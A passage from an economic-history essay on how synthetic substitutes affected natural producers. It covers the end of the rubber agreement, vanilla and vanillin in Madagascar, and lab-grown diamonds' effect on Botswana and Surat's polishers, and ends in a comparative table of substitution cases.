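| 179 to 242 | stayed out of the market |
| 168 to 179 | could buy |
| Below 168 | had to buy |

Members reviewed the reference price regularly and moved it towards the market price, so the scheme could reduce price swings but not keep the price high for long. A higher target would have encouraged tyre makers to use more synthetic rubber. Two further agreements continued the scheme into the 1990s.

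The Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 brought the agreement to an end. The price of rubber fell steeply in dollars but much less in the currencies the agreement used to measure it, because those currencies had also lost value. Exporters complained that the agreement's manager was not buying enough rubber. Malaysia and Thailand withdrew, and the agreement ended in October 1999. Natural rubber's share of the market has risen since then.

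### Policy, demand and chemistry

The growers needed both a growing market and a product that tyre makers could not fully replace. Chile's experience shows that demand growth alone would not have saved them. World nitrogen use also grew, yet by 1932–33 Chile supplied only 7 percent of it. With the same share of the 1970 rubber market, growers would have sold about 630,000 tonnes instead of 3 million, even though the market had doubled in ten years.

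The effect of policy is harder to assess, but a comparison with Indonesia helps. Dunham put Indonesia's rubber area at 4.9 million acres (about 2 million hectares), roughly the same as Malaysia's. Most of it belonged to smallholders who tapped old, unimproved trees, often in regrowing forest, and Indonesia had no replanting programme on Malaysia's scale. In 1970 it produced about 800,000 tonnes, or some 400 kilos a hectare, which was no more than Malaya's yield just after the war.

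Indonesian rubber survived too, despite weak support. A family that grows its own food and taps a few hectares of old trees has very low cash costs, so it can keep selling at prices that would ruin an estate with a large payroll. Indonesia now produces around 2 million tonnes a year, far more than Malaysia. But with weak support, its growers got much less rubber from each hectare and each day's work.

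The comparison is imperfect because Indonesia differed from Malaysia in more than its weak support for smallholders. It also went through political upheaval in the 1950s and 1960s and took over its Dutch estates. In addition, Indonesian growers could use trees that Malaysian scientists had bred. The comparison still suggests that demand and chemistry kept a market open for natural rubber, while Malaysian policy raised what growers could earn from it. Writers who cite Malaysia as proof that government research can rescue a threatened crop give the research too much credit for the crop's survival and perhaps too little for its effect on incomes.

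Malaysia has since largely stopped producing natural rubber. The Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Monthly Rubber Statistics* (2026) shows output of 79,247 tonnes in the last quarter of 2025 and 71,013 in the first quarter of 2026. Xinhua's *Malaysia's natural rubber production falls in Q3* (2026) gives 88,093 tonnes for the third quarter, 35 percent more than in the second. These figures imply about 300,000 tonnes in twelve months, a fifth of what Malaysia produced in the mid-1970s and about 2 percent of world output. Most of the fall came while world demand for natural rubber was rising, so synthetic rubber cannot be the main reason. Landowners found a more profitable crop, and workers found better jobs than tapping.

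## Vanillin: a cheap synthetic beside a costly natural crop

Natural rubber kept about half of its market because tyre makers needed it. Natural vanilla now supplies well under 1 percent of the world's vanillin, its main flavour compound, yet farmers grow many times more vanilla than they did in the nineteenth century. Most of these farmers live in Madagascar, where they are now in serious trouble, though cheap synthetic vanillin is not the main reason.

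### One compound among many

Vanilla is the seed pod, or "bean", of a climbing orchid from Mexico and Central America. A green bean has almost no smell. Workers scald it, keep it warm and damp, and dry it over several months. During this curing, enzymes free the vanillin from the sugar it is bound to in the fresh bean. Five or six kilos of green beans make one kilo of cured beans, of which about 2 percent is vanillin. More than 200 other compounds add woody, smoky and fruity notes.

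*Vanillin from China* (2024), a US International Trade Commission report on cheap Chinese imports, treats vanilla extract as a different product from vanillin because extract is a mixture and vanillin is a single substance. The vanillin molecule is the same whether it comes from a bean, a refinery or a fermentation tank. Synthetic vanillin is therefore a perfect substitute for the vanillin in a bean but only a partial one for vanilla, which gives vanilla growers some protection. Chile's nitrate industry lacked this protection because farmers bought nitrate only for its nitrogen.

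### From pine sap to petrochemicals

Two German chemists, Ferdinand Tiemann and Wilhelm Haarmann, made vanillin in 1874 from coniferin, a substance in the sap of conifers. Haarmann began manufacturing it in Holzminden within about a year. Producers later switched to other raw materials.

| Period | Main new source of vanillin |
|---|---|
| 1870s | Conifer sap |
| From the 1890s | Clove oil |
| From the 1930s | Lignin in the waste liquor of paper mills |
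| From the 1970s | Guaiacol made from petrochemicals |
| From about 2000 | Fermentation, first of a compound in rice bran and later of sugar |

Each change of raw material could displace earlier suppliers. Clove oil came from islands such as Zanzibar and Madagascar, whose growers lost customers when paper mills offered a cheaper material. By 1981 a single mill at Thorold in Ontario supplied about 60 percent of the world's synthetic vanillin, but it stopped production later that decade as petrochemical vanillin took over.

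The French firm Rhône-Poulenc developed the petrochemical route to vanillin in the 1970s. Synthetic vanilla is older than that, although Dodwell's 2018 newspaper column, *Why Madagascar's dependency on vanilla extracts a high price on economic growth*, dates it to that decade. Rhône-Poulenc's successor, Solvay, makes vanillin this way in Louisiana. The factory reacts phenol with hydrogen peroxide to make pyrocatechol, then turns that into guaiacol and, through one more intermediate, into vanillin. With a small change of ingredients, the same equipment makes ethylvanillin, which does not occur in vanilla beans and tastes two to four times as strong as vanillin.

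In the mid-1870s a kilo of vanillin cost several thousand marks. By the First World War the price had fallen below 100 marks, and in the 2010s it was about $15. At $15 a kilo, the 20 grams of vanillin in a kilo of cured beans are worth 30 cents. Madagascar's beans sold for an average of $38 a kilo at the end of 2025. In terms of the price ceiling, *c* was 30 cents and the quality premium *q* was at least $37.70, so growers' income from vanilla depends almost entirely on the premium.

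### Where vanilla grew after 1874

World totals for 1874 are uncertain, but the crop was small. In 1898 Madagascar, Réunion and the Comoros together produced about 200 tonnes of cured beans, roughly 80 percent of the world crop, which puts the total at about 250 tonnes. Mwangi's June 2026 report, *Madagascar's vanilla crisis deepens*, puts world demand at about 2,500 tonnes a year. Natural output has therefore risen roughly tenfold since the 1890s, even though synthetic vanillin was already on sale before then.

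The synthetic market grew much faster. The world now uses something like 20,000 tonnes of vanillin a year, and the 2,500 tonnes of beans it buys contain only about 50 tonnes, or a quarter of 1 percent. Growers did not lose most of the other 99.75 percent, since most of this demand exists only because vanillin is cheap. Manufacturers put it in biscuits, vitamins and laundry detergent, and few of them would have bought beans instead. Meeting the whole demand from beans would also take a million tonnes of them a year, 400 times what the world now buys, and workers would have to pollinate every flower by hand.

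The synthetic also did not cause vanilla's moves from one region to another. Mexico had almost no competition at first, because the orchid rarely set fruit elsewhere without its native pollinators. In 1841 Edmond Albius, a 12-year-old enslaved boy on the French island of Réunion, found a quick way to pollinate the flower with a sliver of wood and his thumb. Réunion's planters used his method to compete with Mexico decades before anyone made vanillin in a factory. Planters later took the crop from Réunion to Madagascar, which had more land and cheaper labour. Dodwell cites the journalist David Pilling, who called Madagascar one of the few places "poor enough to make the laborious process of hand pollination worthwhile". Mexico's growers, like the Amazon's rubber tappers, lost their lead mainly to growers with lower costs.

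Synthetic vanillin may well have held down the price of vanilla beans in these years, but farmers in Madagascar still planted more.

### Why some buyers still pay

Taste accounts for part of natural vanilla's higher price. Its minor flavour compounds are easiest to notice in ice cream or custard. Baking drives many of them off, so a biscuit maker loses less flavour by using vanillin. Ingredients Network's *US tariffs threaten hard to replace food* lists premium desserts, dairy products and confectionery among the uses where natural vanilla is hard to replace.

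The law supports the remaining demand for natural vanilla. In the United States, a gallon of vanilla extract must contain the flavour of at least 13.35 ounces of beans. A manufacturer can call a product "vanilla ice cream" only if it contains no artificial vanilla flavour. If it contains both and the natural flavour predominates, the name must be "vanilla flavored". If the artificial flavour predominates, the label must call it artificial. In the European Union, at least 95 percent of the flavouring in a "natural vanilla flavouring" must come from vanilla.

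These rules protect the word "vanilla" better than the word "natural". A firm that makes vanillin by fermentation can generally sell it as a natural flavouring, though not as vanilla. Food companies that want "natural" on the label can therefore use vanillin that comes from neither petrochemicals nor vanilla farms. They pay extra for it. One purchaser told the USITC that natural vanillin could cost far more than synthetic. The molecule is identical, so taste cannot explain that part of the premium.

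A label is worth paying for only if someone can detect false claims. The vanilla orchid absorbs carbon differently from most plants, so its vanillin contains a slightly higher proportion of the isotope carbon-13 than vanillin from wood or petroleum. Laboratories can measure this difference, but sellers of human-made services might find it hard to offer a similar check.

The premium also depends on decisions by a few large food companies. Around 2015, General Mills, Hershey's, Kellogg, Nestlé and others turned towards natural ingredients, and demand for vanilla beans rose. Dodwell thought these commitments were precarious because vanilla had become so expensive. A company that has promised natural ingredients can still use less vanilla, switch to fermented vanillin or drop the promise.

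Natural indigo also kept a small market, but the market for natural vanilla was large enough to support more growers than the whole vanilla trade had employed in the 1890s.

### Two predictions of ruin

In the late 1980s the Californian company Escagenetics was trying to grow vanilla plant cells in tanks. Such cells could make many of the bean's flavour compounds, not just vanillin, so they threatened the part of the market that growers still held. The campaign group RAFI warned that tens of thousands of farmers in Madagascar could lose their livelihoods. Escagenetics never produced the flavour cheaply on a large scale, and it went bankrupt in the 1990s.

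The second warning came in the 2010s from Friends of the Earth and the ETC Group, RAFI's successor. Evolva, a Swiss company, had engineered yeast that turned sugar into vanillin, and brought it to market in 2014 with International Flavors & Fragrances, a large American flavour firm. The two groups argued that selling this vanillin as natural would undercut growers. The price of beans instead rose from about $20 a kilo to a peak of $600 in early 2018, by Dodwell's figures. Food companies wanted more natural vanilla when Madagascar had too little to sell, and a cyclone in 2017 made the shortage worse.

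The first prediction failed because the technology did, so it provides little evidence of how growers would have coped with a good copy of the whole flavour. The failure of the second prediction is more reassuring, since the product went on sale and growers still received record prices. But yeast that makes only vanillin competes most directly with other vanillin. A cheap process that also reproduced the other compounds would be a more serious rival, and nobody has yet tested vanilla's premium against one.

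### Boom, price floor and glut

The price of vanilla has swung violently for reasons that have little to do with the cost of making vanillin.

| Date | Price of cured vanilla ($ per kilo) |
|---|---|
| 2003 | about 500 |
| 2005 | about 25 |
| About 2013 | 20 |
| Early 2018 | 600 |
| Last quarter of 2024 | 63.60 |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 38 |

The last two figures are average export prices from Madagascar's central bank, as reported by Mwangi. The earlier ones are rougher market prices. Other tree and vine crops show the same pattern. A new vine takes about three years to bear, so a high price brings no extra beans at first and too many later. After the 2003 peak, farmers planted more in Madagascar, Uganda, India and Papua New Guinea, demand weakened, and the price fell by 95 percent in two years.

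After the 2018 peak, Madagascar's government tried to prevent another crash by prohibiting exports below $250 a kilo from July 2020. The country supplies over 70 percent of the world's vanilla, according to Pacific Trade Invest's *The Floor and Ceiling of Vanilla Pricing*, so it had some power over the price, but it could not make anyone buy at $250. Farmers and collectors had plenty of unsold beans by the time the government dropped the minimum in 2023, according to Mintec's *Madagascar lifts minimum export price on vanilla*. The government replaced it with a ban on exporting below "cost price", which the rules did not define and traders put at about $140 to $150. The trade ministry later let exporters negotiate freely and published only non-binding reference prices, which Capmad's *Liberalization of vanilla prices in Madagascar* gives as $15 for powder, $25 for red vanilla and $50 for the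 best black beans.

Madagascar then exported about 4,300 tonnes in the 2023–24 season, more than twice its yearly average for 2017–20 and 1,800 tonnes more than the whole world was using. Some of this must have been stock that had piled up under the minimum price. The policy had delayed the fall and probably made it steeper, because it encouraged farmers to keep planting and discouraged companies from buying.

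### Rescue measures in 2026

In June 2026 a new public body, the Alliance de la Vanille Madagascar, agreed to buy 600 tonnes of cured vanilla from the trade. For every kilo they sell to the alliance, sellers must buy five kilos of green beans from farmers. Mwangi puts the cost at up to $38 million, or $63 a kilo, which looks too high. allAfrica's *Le stock de vanille acheté sous conditions* (2026) lists the alliance's prices as 70,000 to 140,000 ariary a kilo, depending on grade, or roughly $16 to $31 at 4,500 ariary to the dollar. The $38 million is more likely the alliance's total reserves, of which it planned to spend up to 40 percent. Spending the full 40 percent would come to about $15 million, or $25 a kilo.

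Even the full 600 tonnes would absorb only a third of the excess from 2023–24. The first call for sellers covered just 75 tonnes in the regions of Diana and Sofia, leaving out Sava, where the most people depend on the crop. Georges Geeraerts, who heads the exporters' association, objected that the alliance would still own the vanilla and might sell it later. By July the association opposed using money inherited from the previous vanilla council for the purchases, according to Africa Intelligence's *Vanilla exporters challenge use of old CNV vanilla council's funds* (2026). Geeraerts's objection is sound as far as the world price goes, since buyers know the stock is there, but the duty to buy green beans could still give farmers cash during a bad season.

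The government has also opened up the export trade, approving nearly 300 exporters for 2026–27, up from 90 the season before, according to Africa Intelligence's *Colonel Michaël Randrianirina liberalises vanilla sector* (2026). Officials said they wanted to end monopoly and hoped the new exporters would find new customers, according to allAfrica's *Les producteurs de vanille retrouvent espoir* (2026). More competition among exporters could raise the grower's share of the price, but it will not make the world use more vanilla.

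Not everyone in the trade describes a glut. In FreshPlaza's *High prices for Malgashi vanilla this season*, an exporter reports that a cyclone destroyed pods and stocks, pushing prices up. This is one firm's experience, and it may be accurate only for the areas the storm hit.

### The American tariffs

Madagascar supplies about 78 percent of American vanilla imports, so it had reason to fear the 47 percent tariff that President Trump announced in April 2025, as The Journal's *What Trump's order means for vanilla prices* reported. Food Dive warned that the tariffs could push food companies towards artificial flavourings. The United States instead charged 10 percent while countries negotiated and 15 percent from August, according to the American Spice Trade Association's *Trade & Tariff Tracker* (2025). In November, the White House's *Modifying the Scope of the Reciprocal Tariff* (2025) exempted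 a list of farm products that included vanilla beans. In September 2026 the United States extended its trade preferences for African countries to the end of 2028, but this does little for vanilla because the ordinary American duty on it is already zero.

The tariff can explain only a small part of the fall in price. If American importers had refused to pay more than $63.60 a kilo including the 15 percent duty, exporters would have received $55.30, a loss of $8.30. The actual fall was $25.60. Even the $8.30 overstates the tariff's effect, because much of Madagascar's vanilla went to other countries and the exemption covered half of the quarter.

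### What the grower receives

Dodwell writes that growers get about $2 when an importer pays $70 a kilo, which would be less than 3 percent. But the $2 seems likely to be the price of a kilo of green beans, and it takes at least five kilos of those to make one kilo of cured vanilla. The growers' share would then be at least 14 percent.

The 2026 purchase scheme sets a minimum of 10,000 ariary a kilo for long green beans, or 50,000 ariary for the five kilos needed to make a kilo of cured vanilla. That is 36 percent of what the alliance pays for the best grade and about 29 percent of the average export price of late 2025. Farmers may receive less, since the minimum applies only to firms that join the scheme and officials cannot watch every village sale. Even at the minimum, a family that picks 100 kilos of long beans in a year earns about $220.

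### Price swings and substitution

Overproduction and old stocks explain the fall in Madagascar's vanilla price in 2025 much better than substitution does. If cheap vanillin were driving down the price of beans, the price should have held up that year, because synthetic vanillin became more expensive in two of the largest markets. Instead it fell by 40 percent. In June the European Union put a duty of 131.1 percent on Chinese vanillin, according to Agence Europe's *EU imposes definitive anti-dumping duty on Chinese vanillin* (2025). The same month USITC (2025) ruled that Chinese imports were injuring American industry, which allowed duties there too.

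Substitution hurts growers mainly after a boom. When beans sell for hundreds of dollars a kilo, some food companies change their recipes to use vanillin, and they may not switch back when prices fall. Solvay told the USITC that customers hesitate to change a recipe that works. Growers can therefore lose some customers permanently after a price spike, while the same spike draws in new growers to compete for the rest. Nobody has measured the size of this loss. Steadier prices would reduce it, but a minimum price of $250 was a poor way to get them because it gave companies the same reason to switch to vanillin as a shortage would.

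The damage also depends on what growers can do instead. Dodwell recounts that Indian farmers stopped growing vanilla when the price dropped below $40 around 2013. Farmers in Madagascar had no comparable alternative and kept growing it. The price is below $40 again, and hundreds of thousands of rural households in Madagascar still depend on the crop.

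## Lab-grown diamonds: a substitution still under way

Diamond miners compete with a copy of their whole product, whereas vanilla growers compete mainly with a copy of one compound in their crop. A diamond is carbon in which every atom bonds to four others in a regular lattice. A lab-grown stone has the same lattice, so it is a real diamond, chemically and visually identical to a mined one, as SBS News' *Welcome to the era of the 'very affordable' diamond* (2026) explains.

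Manufacturers grow diamonds in two ways. In the first, a press holds graphite and molten metal at about 1,400 °C and more than 50,000 times atmospheric pressure. The carbon dissolves in the metal and crystallises on a small diamond seed. In the second, called chemical vapour deposition, thin slices of diamond sit in a chamber of methane and hydrogen. Microwaves heat the gas until its molecules break up, and carbon atoms settle on the slices layer by layer. Either method takes only weeks. Laboratories can tell grown stones from mined ones by their growth patterns and trace elements, but a jeweller with a magnifying glass cannot.

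General Electric made diamonds in a press in 1954, but only as grit for cutting tools. It produced gem-sized stones in 1970, at great expense, and firms did not sell colourless ones to jewellers in quantity until the 2010s. Diamond miners therefore had more than half a century's warning, far more than the planters of Bihar had.

### Prices and market share

The table shows American retail prices for a one-carat stone.

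| | Grown | Mined | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2018 | $3,625 | $6,600 | $2,975 |
| About 2022 | $1,615 | $6,705 | $5,090 |
| 2026 | $792 | $4,661 | $3,869 |

The first two rows give estimates by the diamond analyst Paul Zimnisky, published in National Jeweler, for stones of the same colour and clarity. The 2026 prices are averages from the data firm Tenoris, reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Lab-grown diamond prices plunge 96% as global production surges*, so comparisons with the earlier rows are rough.

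Grown stones became cheap because factories, mostly in China and India, raised their output of jewellery-quality stones from about 6 million carats in 2020 to more than 60 million in 2025. Buyers spent part of the saving on larger stones. According to Axios' *Rings get bigger as lab-grown diamonds catch up to naturals* (2024), the average grown stone weighed 1.2 carats and cost $3,887 in 2020, compared with 1.9 carats and $2,657 in 2024, a 57 percent fall in price per carat. The decline may be nearly over. JCK's *Lab-Grown Diamond Prices Show Signs of Stabilizing* (2026) reported in July that it was slowing, and by September the prices of some polished grown stones in India had risen by 20 to 25 percent.

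The price of mined diamonds held up until May 2022, when it peaked at $6,819, and had fallen to $4,997 by December 2024, according to World Diamond Council figures in The Star's *When diamonds lose their sparkle* (2025). The 2026 average is 32 percent below the peak. In *Diamonds may not be forever, at least in value terms*, Randall (2026) gives a fall of 51 percent, most likely because he uses trade prices, and retailers pass on only part of a fall in those.

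Nobody publishes a single series for the market share of grown stones, so the figures for different years measure different things.

| Year | Grown share | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2018 | under 1% | world sales of diamond jewellery |
| 2018 | under 1.5% | diamond sales of specialist US jewellers |
| 2019 | over 2% | the same |
| 2020 | about 3.5% | the same |
| 2021 | nearly 5% | the same |
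| 2023 | 18.4% | world sales of diamond jewellery |
| 2024 | almost half | US engagement rings bought |
| 2025 | over half | US couples who got engaged |
| 2026 | 51% | newly appraised US engagement rings |

The figures up to 2021 are estimates by Zimnisky and another analyst, Edahn Golan, in National Jeweler. The 2023 figure is also Zimnisky's, from an NBC News report quoted by Human Progress. That report gives the 2017 share as 2 percent, so he may have revised his early estimates. The last three rows come from Polity (2025), a wedding magazine's survey reported in The Jerusalem Post, and an insurer's records reported in Stacker's *Lab-grown diamonds reach 51% of new engagement rings in 2026* (2026).

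Grown diamonds' share of spending is much smaller than their share of rings. If 51 of 100 buyers choose a one-carat grown stone at $792 and 49 choose a mined one at $4,661, grown stones bring in only 15 percent of the total. The true figure is higher because people buy larger grown stones. But miners care about lost sales, and at these prices a customer who switches takes away almost six dollars of mined sales for every dollar spent on the grown stone.

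The industry's advisers underestimated how far lab-grown diamonds would replace natural ones. The long-term outlook in Bain's *The Global Diamond Industry 2018* (2018) allowed for lab-grown stones to replace 5 to 10 percent of demand for natural diamonds.

### Botswana

According to an Institute for Security Studies analysis in allAfrica's *Botswana's Boko Doubles Down on Diamond Industry* (2026), diamonds have historically made up roughly a quarter of Botswana's gross domestic product (GDP) and at least 70 percent of its exports, and have brought the government a third of its revenue. Most of the country's diamonds come from Debswana, a 50-50 venture between the government and the major diamond company De Beers.

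Debswana responded to weak demand by cutting output 27 percent in 2024, to about 18 million carats, and planned to mine only 15 million in 2025, according to Singapore's NTU (2025). The 2025 plan was almost 40 percent below the 2023 level. Botswana's current account, which records trade and other income from abroad, was in surplus by 1.5 percent of GDP in 2023 but in deficit by 4.2 percent a year later, according to the IMF (2025).

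The IMF also reports that mining output fell by 24 percent in 2024, while the rest of the economy grew by 2.8 percent and GDP shrank by 3 percent. For all three figures to be right, mining must have made up a little over a fifth of the economy. Its decline took about 5 percentage points off growth, and the rest of the economy added about 2.

The rest of the economy kept growing partly because the government kept spending. Its deficit reached 7.1 percent of GDP in the 2024/25 financial year, as mineral revenue fell and current spending rose. Public debt passed 30 percent of GDP, and foreign reserves shrank to about five months of imports. In the 2026 budget, the finance minister expected debt to exceed the legal limit, according to BusinessDay (2026). The treasury absorbed much of the initial loss, as Chile's did when its nitrate industry failed. Households are now bearing some of the loss.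 In July 2025 the authorities let the currency, the pula, weaken faster, and the IMF expected this to raise consumer prices.

Forecasters had expected a short slump. In September 2024, IMF (2024) projected growth of 1 percent for that year, average growth of 5 percent over the following two years, and a strong diamond recovery in 2025. Instead, the economy shrank by 2.8 percent in 2024, according to the latest estimate, and by another 0.7 percent in 2025.

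Botswana's economy began to recover in 2026. GDP grew 8.7 percent in the second quarter, the fastest rate in nearly five years, according to official statistics reported in *Diamonds light the way again as economy roars back!* (Lute, 2026). Growth was high partly because it was measured against a year of deep production cuts. The government raised its forecast for 2026 from 3.1 to 3.8 percent, according to *Botswana raises growth forecast as diamond market recovers* (Masendu, 2026).

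Neighbouring Namibia also mines diamonds, but it has other exports. IMF (2026) finds that the country's economy still grew by 1.7 percent in 2025 because uranium and services partly made up for a weak diamond sector.

### India's cutters and polishers

About 90 percent of the world's diamonds go to India for cutting and polishing, according to The Business of Fashion, and most of that work is done in Surat, Gujarat. Unlike miners, polishers there can work on lab-grown stones with the same skills and wheels, and many have done so. From January to May 2026, India exported more lab-grown diamonds than mined ones by volume, according to Business Standard's *India's natural diamond exports decline amid rise of lab-grown gems* (2026).

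Polishers can stay in their trade and still lose income. A grown stone takes about as much work to polish as a mined one, but its low price leaves less money for the polisher. In IDEX Online's *Surat Lab Grown Sector Calls for End to Heavy Discounts*, the president of the city's association of grown-diamond makers warned that falling prices were squeezing both profits and wages. The same article reports the price rise of 20 to 25 percent, so either the rise was very recent or it did not reach everyone.

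Surat's diamond workers have lost hours too. In August 2024 Kiran Gems, one of the city's largest employers, sent 50,000 workers home for ten days to cut output. Two years later, after a series of strikes, polishers in Gujarat were demanding higher wages. *Gujarat* (The Blunt Times, 2026) reports that they complained of financial distress and slow help from the labour department.

Job losses are hard to count because many polishers work informally and are paid by the piece. The largest recent figure comes from Bhavnagar, a smaller cutting centre in Gujarat. Local industry representatives told IDEX Online's *Diamond Downturn* that as many as 100,000 people there had lost their livelihoods or moved into other occupations. Those who changed occupations may be a large share, so the figure is not a count of the unemployed. The closure of up to 800 of the 1,500 to 2,000 diamond offices in one commercial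 building is firmer evidence of the decline.

IANS's *Surjewala seeks welfare board for Surat diamond workers* (2026) quotes an opposition politician who said that 1.2 to 1.4 million workers were in difficulty and that diamond exports had halved from $24 billion to $12 billion. His number of workers looks high, but his export figures are plausible. India's gem export council recorded cut diamond exports of $24.4 billion in 2021–22 and $13.3 billion in 2024–25.

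In May 2025, Gujarat's government offered to pay a year's school fees, up to 13,500 rupees (about $160) a child, for polishers who had lost their jobs since March 2024. Small workshops could get subsidised loans and a year without electricity duty. The aid kept children in school but did not replace a wage. The opposition politician who spoke to IANS wanted a welfare board that would guarantee polishers' pay for up to 24 months and cover their medical costs.

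### Other causes of the slump

Miners had other problems besides grown stones. Fortune (2025) lists inflation, a weak luxury market, fewer marriage proposals after the pandemic and falling demand in China. According to Jeffay (2026), an IMF paper attributes the miners' problems to grown stones, sanctions on Russian diamonds and a cyclical downturn, especially in China. The IMF does not say how much each contributed, and no published estimate isolates the effect of grown stones.

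The American tariffs came too late to be the main cause. The United States raised its tariff on Indian goods to 50 percent in August 2025. By December 2024, about 84 percent of the fall in the retail price of mined stones from the 2022 peak to the 2026 average had already happened, as had most of the loss in India's exports. The tariffs may well have hurt polishers in late 2025, since America is their largest market.

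Differences between types of stone suggest that lab-grown diamonds are replacing mined ones. A general loss of demand should hurt most diamonds, but De Beers made an exceptional price cut in a category of rough stones that faces especially strong competition from lab-grown ones. The price fell 39 percent, from about $1,400 a carat in June 2022 to about $850 in July 2023, though the end of a post-pandemic boom probably caused some of that fall. Randall finds that mid-range mined stones are the most exposed, while the market for rare ones has separated from the rest.

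Lab-grown stones probably account for much more of the miners' losses in America than in China. Axios reported in 2024 that most countries outside America with a tradition of diamond engagement rings still bought mined stones.

Changes in jewellers' stocks make the miners' sales swing more than retail sales. Suppose jewellers sell 100 stones a year and decide to cut their stock from 50 to 30. They buy only 80 that year. The next year, with stocks steady, they buy 100 again, and the miners' sales rise by 25 percent though the public has bought no more. De Beers started 2024 with $2 billion of unsold diamonds and barely reduced that stock during the year. This cycle probably explains much of Botswana's rebound in 2026, because lab-grown stones kept about half of the American engagement-ring market while the mines recovered.

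On this evidence, lab-grown diamonds are probably the main reason that ordinary mined diamonds have become cheaper in America. It is much less certain how far they contributed to Botswana's lost output in 2024.

### Botswana's bet on De Beers

In February 2025 Botswana and De Beers signed a new ten-year sales agreement. It raised the share of Debswana's stones that a state company sells independently from 25 to 30 percent, rising later to 40 percent, and extended Debswana's mining licences to 2054. The initial increase gives Botswana a fifth more stones to sell, but a 17 percent fall in price would cancel the gain. Masendu (2026) reports in *US diamond boom ignites Botswana's P7 Billion hope* that the government also hopes the partnership will bring a development fund of 7 billion pula, roughly half a billion dollars.

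President Duma Boko said in August 2025 that Botswana's reliance on diamonds had "reached its limits". In November 2026 he announced that the country would double its stake in De Beers from 15 to 30 percent. Anglo American, the mining group that owns the other 85 percent, has been trying to sell its stake since 2024. A consortium led by Gareth Penny, a former head of De Beers, would take a majority, and Angola and Namibia would own smaller shares. The sale was not yet final, according to Motseta (2026) in *Diamond-rich Botswana says it will increase its stake in De Beers*.

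Angola expects to pay a low price for 10 percent of De Beers, about $180 million, which values the whole company at about $1.8 billion according to MiningMX's *Angola to pay $180m for 10% stake in De Beers* (2026). In 2011 Anglo American paid $5.1 billion for 40 percent, which valued the company at almost $13 billion. At Angola's price, Botswana's extra 15 percent would cost about $270 million.

One analyst called the purchase "a gamble with the odds heavily stacked against Botswana". The strongest argument for it is that the producing countries would have a say in how De Beers markets their stones, at a price that already allows for a poor outlook. But an investor in Botswana's position would normally buy something else, because the country's exports, tax revenue and mining profits already fall when the diamond market does, and a larger share of De Beers would fall with them.

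Botswana's diversification plans partly share this weakness. In allAfrica's *Botswana* (2026), the head of a state-linked diamond company urged the country to move into later stages of the trade, and valued mining at about $14 billion worldwide, cutting and polishing at $34 billion, and jewellery at $75 billion. The two later figures probably include the cost of stones from the stage before, so the gain from entering those stages is smaller than it looks. Cutters in Botswana would also have to compete with those in Surat, and their work would still depend on demand for diamonds.

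Moving into other industries is harder. The IMF paper on Botswana's growth names as obstacles unreliable electricity, rigid employment rules and poor access to finance, which a quarter of firms complain about. Your Botswana's *IMF flags deepening growth bottlenecks as Botswana's diamond model comes under strain* (2026) adds that growth had been weakening for two decades and that youth unemployment was persistently high, so the country's economic problems began before lab-grown diamonds became cheap.

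### Keeping the two kinds of stone apart

Miners can charge more only if buyers know whether a stone was mined. American rules let sellers call a grown stone a diamond but require them to disclose that it did not come from a mine. In 2025 the Gemological Institute of America, the leading grading laboratory, replaced its detailed grades for grown stones with two classes, "premium" and "standard", because the stones had become so uniform. Detailed grades had made grown and mined stones seem alike, so this change probably helps miners.

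De Beers tried to use price to separate the markets for natural and grown diamonds. In 2018 it launched its own brand of grown stones, Lightbox, at $800 a carat, far below its rivals, so that customers would see them as cheap fashion jewellery. But Americans kept putting grown stones in engagement rings, and De Beers decided in 2025 to close the brand. The average one-carat grown stone now costs $792, close to Lightbox's launch price.

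Advertising for mined stones now stresses rarity and natural imperfections. Botswana has spent a year telling buyers, especially younger ones, that their purchases do good, and by October 2026 it had $73 million to cite as evidence, according to JCK's *With $73 Million in Hand, Botswana Starts Showing Its Receipts* (2026). Mguni (2026) reports in *Diamond sales show recovery in H1* that American sales of mined diamonds rose by 8.8 percent in the first half of 2026. This may reflect the advertising, lower prices or both. Despite this rise, De Beers suspended production at South Africa's largest diamond mine in July.

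### A premium that depends on scarcity

People buy diamonds partly to show that someone spent a lot of money. If an identical-looking stone costs $792, a mined one no longer shows this to anyone who cannot see the certificate. SBS News describes ring owners who would once have been proud of a large stone and now ask online whether it looks too big. Chilean nitrate did not lose its usefulness in this way, since a kilo fertilized as much wheat after the Haber-Bosch process as before it.

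The quality premium *q* in the price ceiling, *c* + *q*, depends partly on the synthetic. A cheaper substitute lowers *c* and, by making diamonds common, may also lower *q*, so the natural price can fall by more than the synthetic price. Retail prices have moved this way since about 2022. Grown stones became $823 cheaper and mined ones $2,044 cheaper, so buyers now pay about $1,220 less for a stone's natural origin.

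Between 2018 and 2022, however, the price of grown stones fell by more than half while that of mined stones rose slightly. The most likely explanation is that grown stones were still rare, making up less than 5 percent of specialist jewellers' sales in 2021, so most people who saw a large diamond assumed it came from a mine. The pandemic boom also supported the price of mined stones. Weak demand in China since then could account for some of the later fall in mined prices, so the prices are consistent with the scarcity argument but don't prove it.

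Scarcity also affects what mine owners should do with unsold stones. In Dasgupta and Stiglitz's model, owners stop holding back stock once a substitute arrives. De Beers and Debswana instead stockpiled diamonds and cut production to support the price. That will pay off if the slump was mostly cyclical, but if lab-grown stones keep eroding the premium on natural ones, Botswana will eventually sell the diamonds it left in the ground for less than it could have got in 2024.

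## What the cases show about speed, place and policy

Earlier substitutions did not all run the same course, which makes it harder for Botswana to decide what to do with its unsold diamonds. The table compares the five cases and adds a sixth, madder. This plant's root gave Europe its most common red dye until chemists learned to make alizarin, the root's main colouring compound.

| | Laboratory synthesis | Commercial launch | Natural share falls below half | Natural output | Main places hit | Who bore the loss | Main policy |
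|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madder | 1869 | by 1872 | by the mid-1880s | almost nil by the early 1900s | Vaucluse, southern France | growers and mills, in unknown proportions | army purchases of red cloth |
| Vanillin | 1874 | about 1875 | date unknown; share now about 0.25% | up about tenfold since the 1890s | Madagascar, mainly from price swings | little loss traceable to the synthetic | naming rules abroad; minimum export price |
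| Indigo | 1878 | 1897 | about 5 years after launch | India's exports down 93% by 1912–13 | Bihar | planters, then their tenants; labourers | public research; later a tenancy law |
| Nitrogen | 1909 | 1913 | within 12 years | Chile's sales down 65% from 1929–30 to 1932–33, then a partial recovery | Tarapacá and Antofagasta | labourers, shopkeepers, owners, treasury | cartels; state-led merger; single exporter |
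| Rubber | 1929 | about 1937 | a little over 20 years; now back to about half | up from 2.0 to 15.5 million tonnes, 1960–2025 | Malaysia and Indonesia, through lower prices | growers and tappers | research and replanting grants, paid for by a levy |
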